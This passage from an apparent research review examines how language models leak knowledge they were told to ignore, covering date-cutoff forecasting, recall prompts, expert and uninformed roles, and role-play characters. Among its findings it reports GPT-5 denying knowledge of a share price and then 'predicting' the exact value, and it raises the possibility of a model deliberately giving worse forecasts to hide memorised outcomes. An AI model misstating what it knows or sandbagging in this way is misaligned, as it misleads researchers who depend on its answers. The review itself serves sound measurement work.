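DeepSeek may have known more about what led up to these events without knowing every outcome. But the cutoff date in the prompt also excluded that period, so using this knowledge would still be leakage.

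By the paper's dates, questions from late 2024 belong to neither of the two main sets. One of its examples of true ignorance is Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast of an Israeli–Lebanese ceasefire. That ceasefire came before the end of 2024, and the model's training data run to January 2025, so it may have known the outcome. If some models did know outcomes in the later set, the baseline is too good and the real gap is larger than reported.

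*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) avoids differences in question difficulty by keeping the question the same and changing only the date. Three open models received US interest rate, growth and inflation figures for one quarter and had to forecast one year ahead. The prompt told them not to use any knowledge from the three years before the forecast or later, except the supplied figures. One version of the prompt gave the true date, such as November 2008, and the other presented the same figures as data from early 2030. A model that used only the figures and its older knowledge should give the same spread of forecasts for both versions.

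None of the three models ignored later events. Over 80 quarters, with 100 forecasts for each version, the forecasts under the true and invented dates differed most clearly around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the true date than under the invented one. DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained this by citing the very low interest rate as a sign of recession. The rate alone can't explain the difference, because with the same rate in "2030" the models emphasized the risk of inflation more. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the explanations and found few direct references to anything after the forecast date.

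A model might also react to the year 2030 for reasons unrelated to leakage. To check, the researchers moved the prompted cutoff to August 2025, close to the models' release, and compared forecasts for various future dates. These differed somewhat, but mostly much less than forecasts for true dates differed from those for invented dates. The models may also have misread the prompt and taken the forecast date as the cutoff. A second test removed this ambiguity by using the same date for both. The forecasts again differed, but in this test the models could legitimately use recent news as background.

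### Direct questions and causal consequences

A cutoff date set in the prompt looks much more successful when the test questions are directly about facts the model was told to ignore. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with three sets of questions. They told each model in the prompt that its memory ended on a certain date and that it must assume it had never learned anything later, even if it seemed obvious.

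| Type of question | Example | Answer expected under the cutoff | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5 |
| Semantic | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The sound of a clock | 70.0 |
| Counterfactual | When will Tokyo hold the Olympics? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2 |

The semantic figure is less impressive than it looks because Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the prompted cutoff moved the model's definition even slightly closer to the old meaning, relative to the new one. Random changes in wording would pass that test about half the time.

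The low score on counterfactual questions is the more important finding. In the example, the barred event is the pandemic, which made the organisers postpone the Games to 2021, but the question doesn't mention it. A direct question asks about the barred fact itself, so the model only has to identify that fact as too recent and give the earlier answer. For the Olympics question, it has to infer that "2021" is a result of the pandemic, that the pandemic came after 2018, and that without it the Games would have kept to their four-year cycle. If the model skips these steps and gives the year that appeared most often with "Tokyo Olympics" in its training data, it never applies the prompted cutoff.

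Reasoning models did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of them and o3 on 48–53%, depending on the prompt, compared with 13–15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14–20% for GPT-4o. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding of a larger gap in reasoning models, because the two studies measure different things. Gao and colleagues check whether the model can name the answer that someone without the later knowledge would give. A model can do this by remembering the pandemic and working out what would have happened otherwise, which uses the barred knowledge. A forecasting question requires a probability, and the model can't reconstruct it this way because nobody knows exactly what it would have been without the later knowledge.

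Most specialist judgements are closer to the forecasts and the Olympics question than to the question about the president. If a coder asks a model to rate how risky a bank looked in 2007, the rating may depend on whether the bank later failed, even though the coder didn't ask about that.

### Recall-based prompts

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) proposes an improvement in which the model must write one or two short sentences before it answers. In Self-Recall, the model states its own restriction, for example that its knowledge ends in December 2017. In Question-Recall, it summarizes relevant facts and their years in one sentence, or states that nothing notable happened before the cutoff.

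What a model has already written influences what it writes next, so a restriction it has just restated may have more effect than one further back in the instructions. Dated facts may also help by steering the answer towards what the model knows from the permitted period. The researchers offer these explanations, but the experiment tests only the effect on answers.

The table shows the percentage of Gao and colleagues' counterfactual questions on which each model chose the answer expected under the cutoff. The first column of figures gives results for one of their prompts, and the other columns give results for that prompt with additions.

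| Model | Prompted cutoff alone | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-Recall | Question-Recall | Self-Recall, then Question-Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 43.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 70.2 |

The combination raised scores by 9 to 20 percentage points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, probably because the model recalled the events it was told to ignore while thinking about the question, much as it recalled Shere Khan when grading the answer about Mowgli. On factual questions, the combination raised Llama's and GPT-4o's scores by 10 to 12 points but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's.

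The gains are more trustworthy than the absolute scores. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o scored 14.4% in the original study and 50.5% in this one. The scores aren't comparable because Asai and colleagues offered four answer options instead of two and dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff.

They also built a test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs set between zero and nine years before the year of the event. The combined prompt raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "no", so a prompt that just made the model more likely to say "no" would also score well. Including events from before the cutoff would have revealed any such bias.

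Recall-based prompts are worth trying, since they add only a sentence or two of output. But Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee true forgetting, and they didn't compare it with a model that lacked the knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a stricter prompt for forecasts that has the model list every fact it will use, and the date each became public, before it starts to reason. The user can check this list, but permitted facts could still lead to an outcome the model already knew, given how clean the reasoning was in Li and colleagues' experiment.

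### Economic data that models recall despite the instruction

Economic statistics allow a more exact test, because a model that has memorized a figure can reproduce it to the decimal. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) first tested GPT-4o's recall by asking it for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to its training cutoff in October 2023. Its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points.

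The researchers then told GPT-4o to use no knowledge from after 2010 and to predict each quarter's economic growth. They put the instruction in the system message (where developers set standing rules), in the user's message with the question, or in both. The last column shows how often GPT-4o correctly predicted whether growth would exceed 2.5%, as a percentage of the quarters after 2010 for which it gave an answer.

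| Place of the instruction | Answered | Refused | Correct when answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 50 | 1 | 98.0 |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7 |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2 |

The instruction had practically no effect when it appeared only in the system message, since GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for the permitted years as well. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were just six of those. When the instruction was in the user's message, it made the model refuse most of the time, which kept the barred figure out of the result but produced no forecast. The model also did worse when it did answer.

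The weaker answers may not be genuine forecasts either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a good forecast could come from skill or memory, and a poor one from real uncertainty or from a model imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. Because the output alone can't show which, this is a strong argument against drawing conclusions from a single constrained forecast. Comparisons over many questions are less affected, because consistently better forecasts for events the training data covers than for events it doesn't are evidence of leakage. Matching scores wouldn't rule leakage out, since the model might have memorized the outcomes and deliberately given worse forecasts.

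The newest of these studies, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a model answers correctly separately from whether it labels its answer as known. It uses 2,226 dated facts about American inflation, share prices, interest rates and the like. The model had to pick a value and, in the same choice, label it as already known or as a prediction. In one version, the prompt added "Assume that today is", followed by a date just before the period in question, and told the model to answer as it would on that date. The accuracy figures in the table exclude prices and economic figures that the model could get right by repeating last month's value. They include all the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions but weight rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally, so always answering "unchanged" would score only a third on those decisions. Guessing would score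 about 27% overall.

| Model | Claims to know, no date (%) | Claims to know, past date (%) | Accuracy, no date (%) | Accuracy, past date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 1 | 76 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 4 | 43 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 46 | 44 | 43 |

Setting a past date almost eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four models, but their accuracy barely changed. When told that it was the end of December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" $55.51, the exact price. For the period covered by its training data, 82% of the answers it labelled as predictions were correct. Its accuracy for later dates was 39%. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often under the past date, and its accuracy also barely changed.

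The prompt only asked the model to answer as of a date and did not forbid later knowledge, so a stricter wording might have done better. The same limitation applies to prompts that cast the model as a character from a past period, where the date is part of the role. Qian and colleagues also show that asking the model what it knows is not a safeguard. With no past date set, GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the facts that it said it did not know. A single test is also not conclusive. In *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models on dated economic decisions, the main measure of hindsight was not stable when a model was run at a different numerical precision.

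Researchers can avoid the problem by testing only on events after the training cutoff or by using models trained only on older text. When a current model must be used on older material, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting names, dates or reported figures usually passes this test. Judging the tone of a 2007 article about house prices fails it, because a model that has learned about the 2008 crash may find the article more worrying than a reader would have at the time. Picking out the "risks" in a company's statement from that year fails for the same reason.

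Knowledge of later events poses little risk to the political scientist's task. Suppose one of her reports describes a gathering in December 2010 in Sidi Bouzid, the Tunisian town where the Arab Spring began. Whether at least ten people made a demand of the government doesn't depend on what happened afterward. But if she also asked the model to rate how serious a threat the gathering posed to the government, its knowledge of the revolution that followed could raise the rating, and an instruction to ignore later events would probably remove only part of the effect.

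## Experiments on expert roles

The political scientist's prompt begins "You are an expert coder of political events", and none of the experiments so far show what effect that sentence has. Some of them also gave the model a role, but in the audit that moved definitions to the wrong labels, for example, the role was always that of an expert political scientist.

An expert role could make the labels more accurate, change the style of the explanations, or keep the model closer to the definition and the report. Only the third effect would reduce leakage, and the other two can occur without it. For example, a model could write like an experienced coder and get most labels right but still count the nurses' strike as a protest.

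People who recommend roles tend not to separate these effects. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends a short role to guide the style, tone and interpretation of the task. Nakamura and colleagues, who compared models with human coders on 14 tasks, list a role among the standard parts of their prompts. They say it directs the model to adopt the relevant expertise and makes its interpretations more consistent. When a task limits the model to certain sources, consistent interpretation is useful, but the expertise may be the outside knowledge that the limit is meant to exclude.

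### Accuracy on exam questions

Most experiments on expert roles use exam questions. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctorate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The second consisted of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. The researchers compared a baseline prompt with eight expert roles, such as a world-class expert in physics "with deep knowledge across all areas of the field", and three roles with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

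On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). With so many comparisons, that gain may well be due to chance. All three low-knowledge roles reduced o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also reduced GPT-4o's.

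On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found no significant gain from expert roles in five of the six models, and they counted nine significant losses. In the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert roles improved accuracy, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8). The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did not benefit. When its role didn't match the subject, it often declined to answer, on average in 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

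The baseline was not quite neutral, since the system message already called the model a very intelligent assistant that follows instructions directly. But Zheng, Pei and colleagues had found much the same result in an earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), where the control contained only the question. They tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with open models from four families, and none did significantly better than no role. Choosing the best role for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy considerably, but their methods for predicting that role often did no better than a random choice. Chance alone would produce roughly this pattern, because some of 162 attempts at a question are likely to succeed.

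*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found somewhat better results for experts. The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Telling a model irrelevant details about itself, such as its name or favourite colour, lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. A small difference between prompts with and without "expert coder" may therefore have little to do with expertise.

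### Gains in tone, losses in recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, propose a reason for the mixed results. They argue that expert roles help with what models learn when developers train them to follow instructions, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interfere with recalling facts learned earlier from large amounts of text. In their first tests, accuracy on MMLU, an older collection of exam questions, fell from 71.6% without an expert role to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. A long "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

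Of the tasks Hu and colleagues tested, the most relevant to source limits is extraction, in which the model pulls details out of a supplied text. They report that long expert roles raised the extraction score by 0.65 on a ten-point scale, the largest gain of any category. Their later comparison of five models is less encouraging. The baseline in the table is each model's default system message, and another language model gave the extraction scores. The two R1 models are small models trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

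| Model | MMLU, baseline (%) | MMLU, matched expert (%) | Extraction, baseline | Extraction, matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 6.15 | 6.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 8.98 | 6.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 5.55 | 7.20 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 7.61 | 6.80 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 7.00 | 6.90 |

Expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy in all five models, but they raised the extraction score in only two. Some of the MMLU losses may not be failures of recall. Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perhaps the role led the model to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

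An expert role lowers exam scores, but that is not a good reason to use one to suppress outside knowledge. A model that recalls facts less accurately is still answering from memory, and nothing in these results suggests that it relies on the supplied text instead.

### Roles in real requests

The most recent study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, is also the most relevant to leakage, although measuring leakage was not its aim. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and then a task. They wrote two versions of each request, with and without the role, and added the same checkable constraints to both, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation to a total of three to five turns.

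The table shows how the role changed three scores, in percentage points. "Depth" measures expert-level reasoning, such as attention to trade-offs and unusual cases. "Support" falls when an answer contains specific facts, such as statistics, names or citations, that have no basis in the prompt or the conversation. "Constraints" is the share of prompts for which a program found that the model met the added constraints.

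| Model | Depth | Support | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | +19.81 | −2.45 | −24.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | +18.45 | −1.60 | −26.95 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | +19.61 | +0.05 | −27.06 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | +19.27 | −0.67 | −28.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.70 | +0.91 | −20.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.22 | −0.95 | −16.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.54 | −1.59 | −29.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.02 | −0.84 | −30.14 |

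One pair of requests asked for a framework and Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The requests were identical except that one included the phrase "as a data scientist". The model described a generic prediction pipeline without the phrase, but with it chose methods suited to rare cases and warned that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The second answer is better for an open request, but if the user had supplied a hospital protocol without that warning and told the model to use nothing else, including the warning would have broken the instruction.

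The support score comes closest to counting added facts, and it fell only slightly. The decline disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, which suggests that roles add unsupported facts mainly by making models write more. If so, this effect matters less to a coder who asks only for a label, although outside knowledge could still influence the label without being stated.

The drop in constraint-following is more worrying. It was large in every model and greatest for constraints on the answer's content rather than its format. Adjusting for length made almost no difference. A source limit also constrains content, so an expert role might weaken it in the same way. However, the study tested rules such as those on keywords and word counts, and a model could break those more often while still keeping to its sources.

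Differences in scoring probably explain why this seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' conclusion that expert roles help models follow formats. A language model that grades a whole answer may score it higher for being well organised and professional, which a program that counts sentences doesn't measure.

### Roles in coding tasks

Experiments on coding texts are closer to the political scientist's work. *Introducing HALC* (Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf, 2025) tested 1,512 combinations of the role and other parts of the prompt. A small open model, Mistral NeMo, decided whether each of 100 German reader comments discussed climate change and whether it discussed a climate movement. The prompt cast the model as a scientist or a chatbot, or gave it no role.

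The role made almost no difference to the model's agreement with human coders. The scientist role changed Krippendorff's alpha by 0.01 and the chatbot role by −0.01, and neither change was statistically significant. Alpha rose by 0.11 when the model coded detailed indicators of a category instead of making one overall decision. The best prompt that worked for both categories gave the model the chatbot role.

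Agreement with human coders doesn't measure leakage, though, because a model that relies on the everyday meaning of a category can still label most comments correctly. Reich and colleagues also did not compare prompts with and without a source limit, so their results cannot show whether a role strengthens or weakens one.

### The missing experiment

Nearly all the accuracy studies use tasks in which outside knowledge is wanted. If a role makes a model draw more on its training, that counts as an improvement in a physics exam but would be leakage in the protest task. A role that has no effect in an exam could still cause leakage in a task with supplied sources. In the exam, the model is already expected to use everything it knows, so the role has little to add, but a task with supplied sources leaves much more outside knowledge for the role to bring in.

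There appears to be no published experiment that varies an expert role and a source limit separately and measures how much outside knowledge enters the answers. The closest is one of the 27 tasks in *Principled Personas*. It has 1,000 questions with passages that name the wrong person, so the passages conflict with the model's outside knowledge. Expert roles improved performance or did no significant harm in all nine models. But the sample prompt tells the model to assume that the passage is true, and the researchers varied only the role, so the task doesn't test the effect of that instruction.

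The wording of some roles is also a problem. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a language model write some of the roles to suit each question. One example role they gave the model describes an expert in applying information from texts about musical authorship, "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That phrase is nearly the same as an instruction to use only the given sources, so any benefit could come from the instruction rather than the expertise.

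The full experiment needs four versions of one prompt: with neither sentence, with only the role, with only the source limit, and with both. The model would label the same texts under each version. Let $L_{rs}$ be the percentage of texts with leakage, where $r$ is 1 if the prompt contains the role and $s$ is 1 if it contains the source limit. The quantity of interest is

$$I = (L_{11} - L_{01}) - (L_{10} - L_{00})$$

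If $I$ is positive, the limit reduces leakage by fewer percentage points when the role is present. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Leakage (%) | No source limit | Source limit |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 30 | 10 |
| Expert role | 32 | 18 |

Here $I$ is (18 − 10) − (32 − 30) = 6. The source limit reduces leakage by 20 points without the role but by only 14 with it. Someone who has already decided to use a source limit can just compare the two figures in the right-hand column.

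The test needs texts for which the supplied rule and outside knowledge lead to different labels. Strikes would work for the protest definition. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, describe a real codebook that places bills about abortion under civil rights, though the models they used often labelled them "health". Such an error suggests that outside knowledge overrode the rule. The researcher could check the model's explanations for information that the sources don't contain, and swap the names of organisations to detect influence that the explanations don't mention.

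She would also need to control for the extra words the role adds. Irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours can affect performance, so the version without a role should contain an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Testing several wordings of the role would show whether a result depends on one phrase. She should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to label a text has avoided leakage without doing the task.

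### Two hypotheses about the role

An expert role may lead a model to use outside knowledge. People consult experts for knowledge beyond the file in front of them, and experts' written opinions usually draw on other cases, common practice and background facts. A model trained to imitate such writing may do the same, especially if the prompt mentions "deep knowledge". The greater depth of answers in Ji and colleagues' study fits this hypothesis. The failure of expert roles to improve exam scores doesn't refute it, because a role can lead a model to use more of its existing knowledge without giving it new knowledge.

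The effect of an expert role may depend on the kind of expertise it names. An authority on protest movements has views about what counts as a protest, whereas an experienced coder has learned to apply definitions she disagrees with. The role "expert coder of political events" could suggest either kind of expert.

The opposing hypothesis is that a narrow role, such as a clerk who reports only what is in the file, reduces leakage by making the task clearer. A familiar job may convey the whole restriction at once, whereas the writer of a list of prohibitions has to anticipate each kind of outside knowledge. There is some evidence that roles can restrict models in this way. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that in Basil and colleagues' study a role sometimes narrowed the answers and kept models from using knowledge they had. But a model given the role of a physicist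 can decline a law question without relying on a supplied text, so this finding does not show that a role would keep a model to its sources.

A narrow role alone is unlikely to keep a model's outside knowledge out of a task. Sun and colleagues' prompt combined a narrow role with an instruction to use only the given sources, and all six models still did worse on contradictory passages.

The clerk role also makes the four-way experiment harder to interpret, because "reports only what the file says" is itself a source limit. In a fair test, the role definition would be only "You are a records clerk", and the restriction would be in a separate sentence. Otherwise the version meant to have no source limit would still contain one, and the comparison would understate the limit's effect.

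## Experiments on roles that should know less than the model

Leakage is hard to identify when a model plays an expert, because an expert is supposed to bring knowledge to the task. This difficulty disappears when the role should know less than the model. Suppose a company tells a model to play a shopper who has never heard of its product and asks for a rating. Any effect of the model's outside knowledge of the product on the rating is leakage. Such roles are therefore the most direct test of whether a role definition can keep knowledge out of a task. They also let market researchers try out surveys on simulated customers, game designers have a model voice their characters, and trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils.

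### Real products and invented twins

Leakage into ratings is hard to detect because no rating is correct. If a model playing the uninformed shopper gives psyllium husk, a plant fibre sold as a supplement, 5 points out of 7, the number doesn't reveal whether the model used what it knows about fibre. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, got around this by giving every real item an invented twin. (They are a different team from the one that swapped reference answers.) The twin of psyllium husk is "Psyllyer humb". The model rates both in the same role and under the same instructions, and the researchers average the difference over many pairs:

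$$d = \text{mean}(r_{\text{real}} - r_{\text{twin}})$$

The twin's rating should reflect the role's general attitude and how the name looks, but no knowledge of the item. If the twins are a fair match, a model that used no outside knowledge would score about zero.

The real items were obscure supplements, skincare items, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. The researchers used a language model from outside the tested families and a program that builds non-words to generate 1,158 candidate twins. They discarded 697 because at least one tested model answered that it recognised the name, and kept 178 of the rest. The real item has a favourable record in 88 of the resulting pairs and an unfavourable one, such as a known hazard, in the other 90.

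Lee and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini 3.5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. When the prompt only described an uninformed person, models in that role still claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items. In the main condition, the prompt therefore also stated that the person had never heard of the item.

In a separate check with 24 real items, two of the models were given this sentence and each answered 96 questions about whether they knew an item. Neither ever claimed to. But with the same kind of sentence in the prompt, the five models rated favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). The difference ranged from 0.188 to 0.407 points across the models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

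The researchers also left the sentence out and kept only the trials in which the model, in its role, denied knowing the item. The difference was 0.391 points when the denial came before the rating and 0.467 when it came after. The sentence may have reduced leakage a little, although the intervals overlap.

When the models played experts who were free to use their knowledge, they rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones, so a third of a point is modest. The uninformed role and the sentence together evidently suppressed most, but not all, of the effect.

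### Leakage in opposite directions

For the items with unfavourable records, signs of leakage appear only when the results are split by subject area. The average difference across all subject areas was 0.077 points, and the interval included zero.

| Area | Favourable record | Unfavourable record |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 |
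| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 |

For household chemicals, the survey asked how safe the item was to use around the home, and the models rated hazardous real chemicals 0.565 points below their twins. For brands, it asked how likely the person was to buy from the company, and the models rated real companies with bad records 0.631 points above their twins. In a survey with equal numbers of both, the average difference would be (−0.565 + 0.631) / 2 = +0.033. Someone who saw only that average would conclude that the role had kept the model's knowledge out, even though both sets of ratings differed from those of their twins by more than half a point.

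Lee and colleagues separate each area's result into two parts. One part, $F$, moves favourable and unfavourable items in the same direction, as mere familiarity with a name might. The other, $S$, moves them apart, as knowledge of their records might:

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{fav}} + d_{\text{unfav}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{fav}} - d_{\text{unfav}}}{2}$$

For household chemicals, $F$ is (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140 and $S$ is (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = +0.425, so most of the effect follows the chemicals' actual records. For brands, $F$ is +0.568 and $S$ is only −0.063, which suggests that the models mainly favored the names of real companies.

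This interpretation assumes that a good record raises a rating as much as a bad one lowers it. That may be wrong for safety, where a known hazard probably counts for more than a known benefit. The negative $F$ for household chemicals could reflect this imbalance, since it would be strange for familiarity itself to make a chemical seem less safe.

The researchers suggest that whether unfavourable items score above or below their twins depends on whether the question asks about the documented fact. Unfavourable items scored 0.359 points below their twins across the two areas with the most direct questions, and 0.438 points above them across the two with the least direct questions. But the researchers chose this grouping after seeing that the overall average was near zero, and the areas differ in their items as well as their questions. Asking both kinds of question about the same items would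 show which difference matters.

### What the twins leave open

The twins may not be a fair match. A shopper who has never heard of psyllium can recognise the word "husk" and guess that the product comes from a plant, but "humb" offers no such clue. Some of the 0.324 points could therefore come from a reasonable reading of the name. The researchers' own checks also found that, across the whole set of candidates, the number of tokens in a name separated real items from twins slightly better than they had intended to allow. Without any role, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points above the twins of unfavourable ones, so the form of a name evidently gives some hint of quality.

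The models rated hazardous household chemicals below their twins, so a general preference for real words cannot explain all the results. The real names may also sound more dangerous, though.

The study also has no human baseline. People who had never heard of either item might also prefer the real names, in which case some of the difference would be realistic. Testing such people on the same pairs, with several twins for each item, would show how much of the difference is leakage. The results are good evidence that the models did not treat the real items as unknown names, but the exact size of the leak is uncertain.

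### Characters from history and fiction

Much of the earlier work on this problem comes from role-play with famous characters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, called it character hallucination. In their example, someone from ancient Rome is asked to write Python code. The character should be confused, but a model playing the part may start coding. They addressed this by fine-tuning a small model for each character on invented scenes, including some in which the character does not understand questions about things it should not know.

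*TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests a less obvious boundary than the one between ancient Rome and Python, by placing characters at a particular moment in a series of novels. For example, Harry Potter in his first year at school should not be able to say whom he will marry. The prompt named the moment and forbade any mention of later facts, much like the date limits in the forecasting experiments. GPT-4o's answers were consistent with the character's knowledge for 90% of questions about events the character had witnessed, but for only 46% of questions about the future.

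The researchers then added a separate step in which the model identified the book and chapter a question referred to before answering it. If the event lay in the character's future, they noted this in the prompt for the answer and instructed the model not to answer. GPT-4o's success rate on questions about future events rose to 94.5%. It could evidently place events in time and withhold them when given such a note, but it often failed to apply the general rule on its own while speaking as the character. The older GPT-3.5 improved much less, from 29% to 47.5%.

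In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it stays within them. They used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. For example, a model playing William Shakespeare has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. The right answer is no. In a separate conversation, the model has to say who taught her to play chess, and the right choice among five options is "I cannot answer that question".

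The test also includes modern concepts that historical characters should not know, such as smartphones. The last two columns of the table show how often a model recognised the boundary in one conversation but did not keep to it in the other. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Recognised boundary | Declined to answer | Gap, people from other worlds or times | Gap, modern concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
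| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 55.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 60.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 30.1 | 18.2 |

When playing a historical character, GPT-5.5 almost always avoided discussing smartphones but answered most questions about specific people the character could not have known, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

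Not every failure in the table leaks a learned fact. On about 570 of the 732 questions about specific people, GPT-4o recognised that its role should not know the answer but answered anyway. It chose the true answer in only 60 of those cases, less than half as many as random choice among the four non-refusal options would have produced. Perhaps it was choosing what an ignorant character might guess. GPT-5.5 gave the true answer in 519 of about 640 such cases. When the researchers had it play the person in question, it gave the same fact in 510 of the 519, so these failures seem to come from what it had learned.

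The prompts assigned the role and told the model to choose the answer the character would most likely give, but they did not forbid outside knowledge. The results therefore show the effect of a role definition alone, and an explicit ban might have helped.

Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer the factual question 80.6% of the time when it had first said, in the same conversation, whether the character knew the person. When the two questions came in separate conversations, it declined 10.4% of the time. They caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with the "no" it had just given. That may still be enough for someone who only needs the character to decline.

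### Facts hidden in the prompt

A researcher can ensure that a model knows a forbidden fact by putting it in the prompt. The model then has to act as if it didn't know the fact, although this isn't outside knowledge in the sense used so far, because the model didn't learn it in training. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses this design in 480 short scenes. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows.

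Every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang scores each reply as

$$D = I(\text{own scene's fact}) - I(\text{twin's fact})$$

where $I$ is 1 if the reply mentions the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A lucky guess is about as likely to match the twin as the scene itself, so guesses cancel out on average. If every reply gave away the hidden fact, the average would be 1, or 100 percentage points.

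Across 11 open models, the leak averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for speech the character could not hear. When asked separately about the character's languages, ten of the 11 models correctly answered in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the speech. In scenes where a model answered correctly, the leak was no smaller, at 68.4 points. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand the speech and then said what it was about: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

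Playing the character seems to have contributed little to the leak. When the models instead wrote the character's line as the scene's author, the leak was only about 6 points smaller. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand cut the leak by about 20 points, from 82 to 62 for unknown languages and from 87 to 68 for unheard speech. The rule also made the models slightly less likely to use facts that the character was allowed to know.

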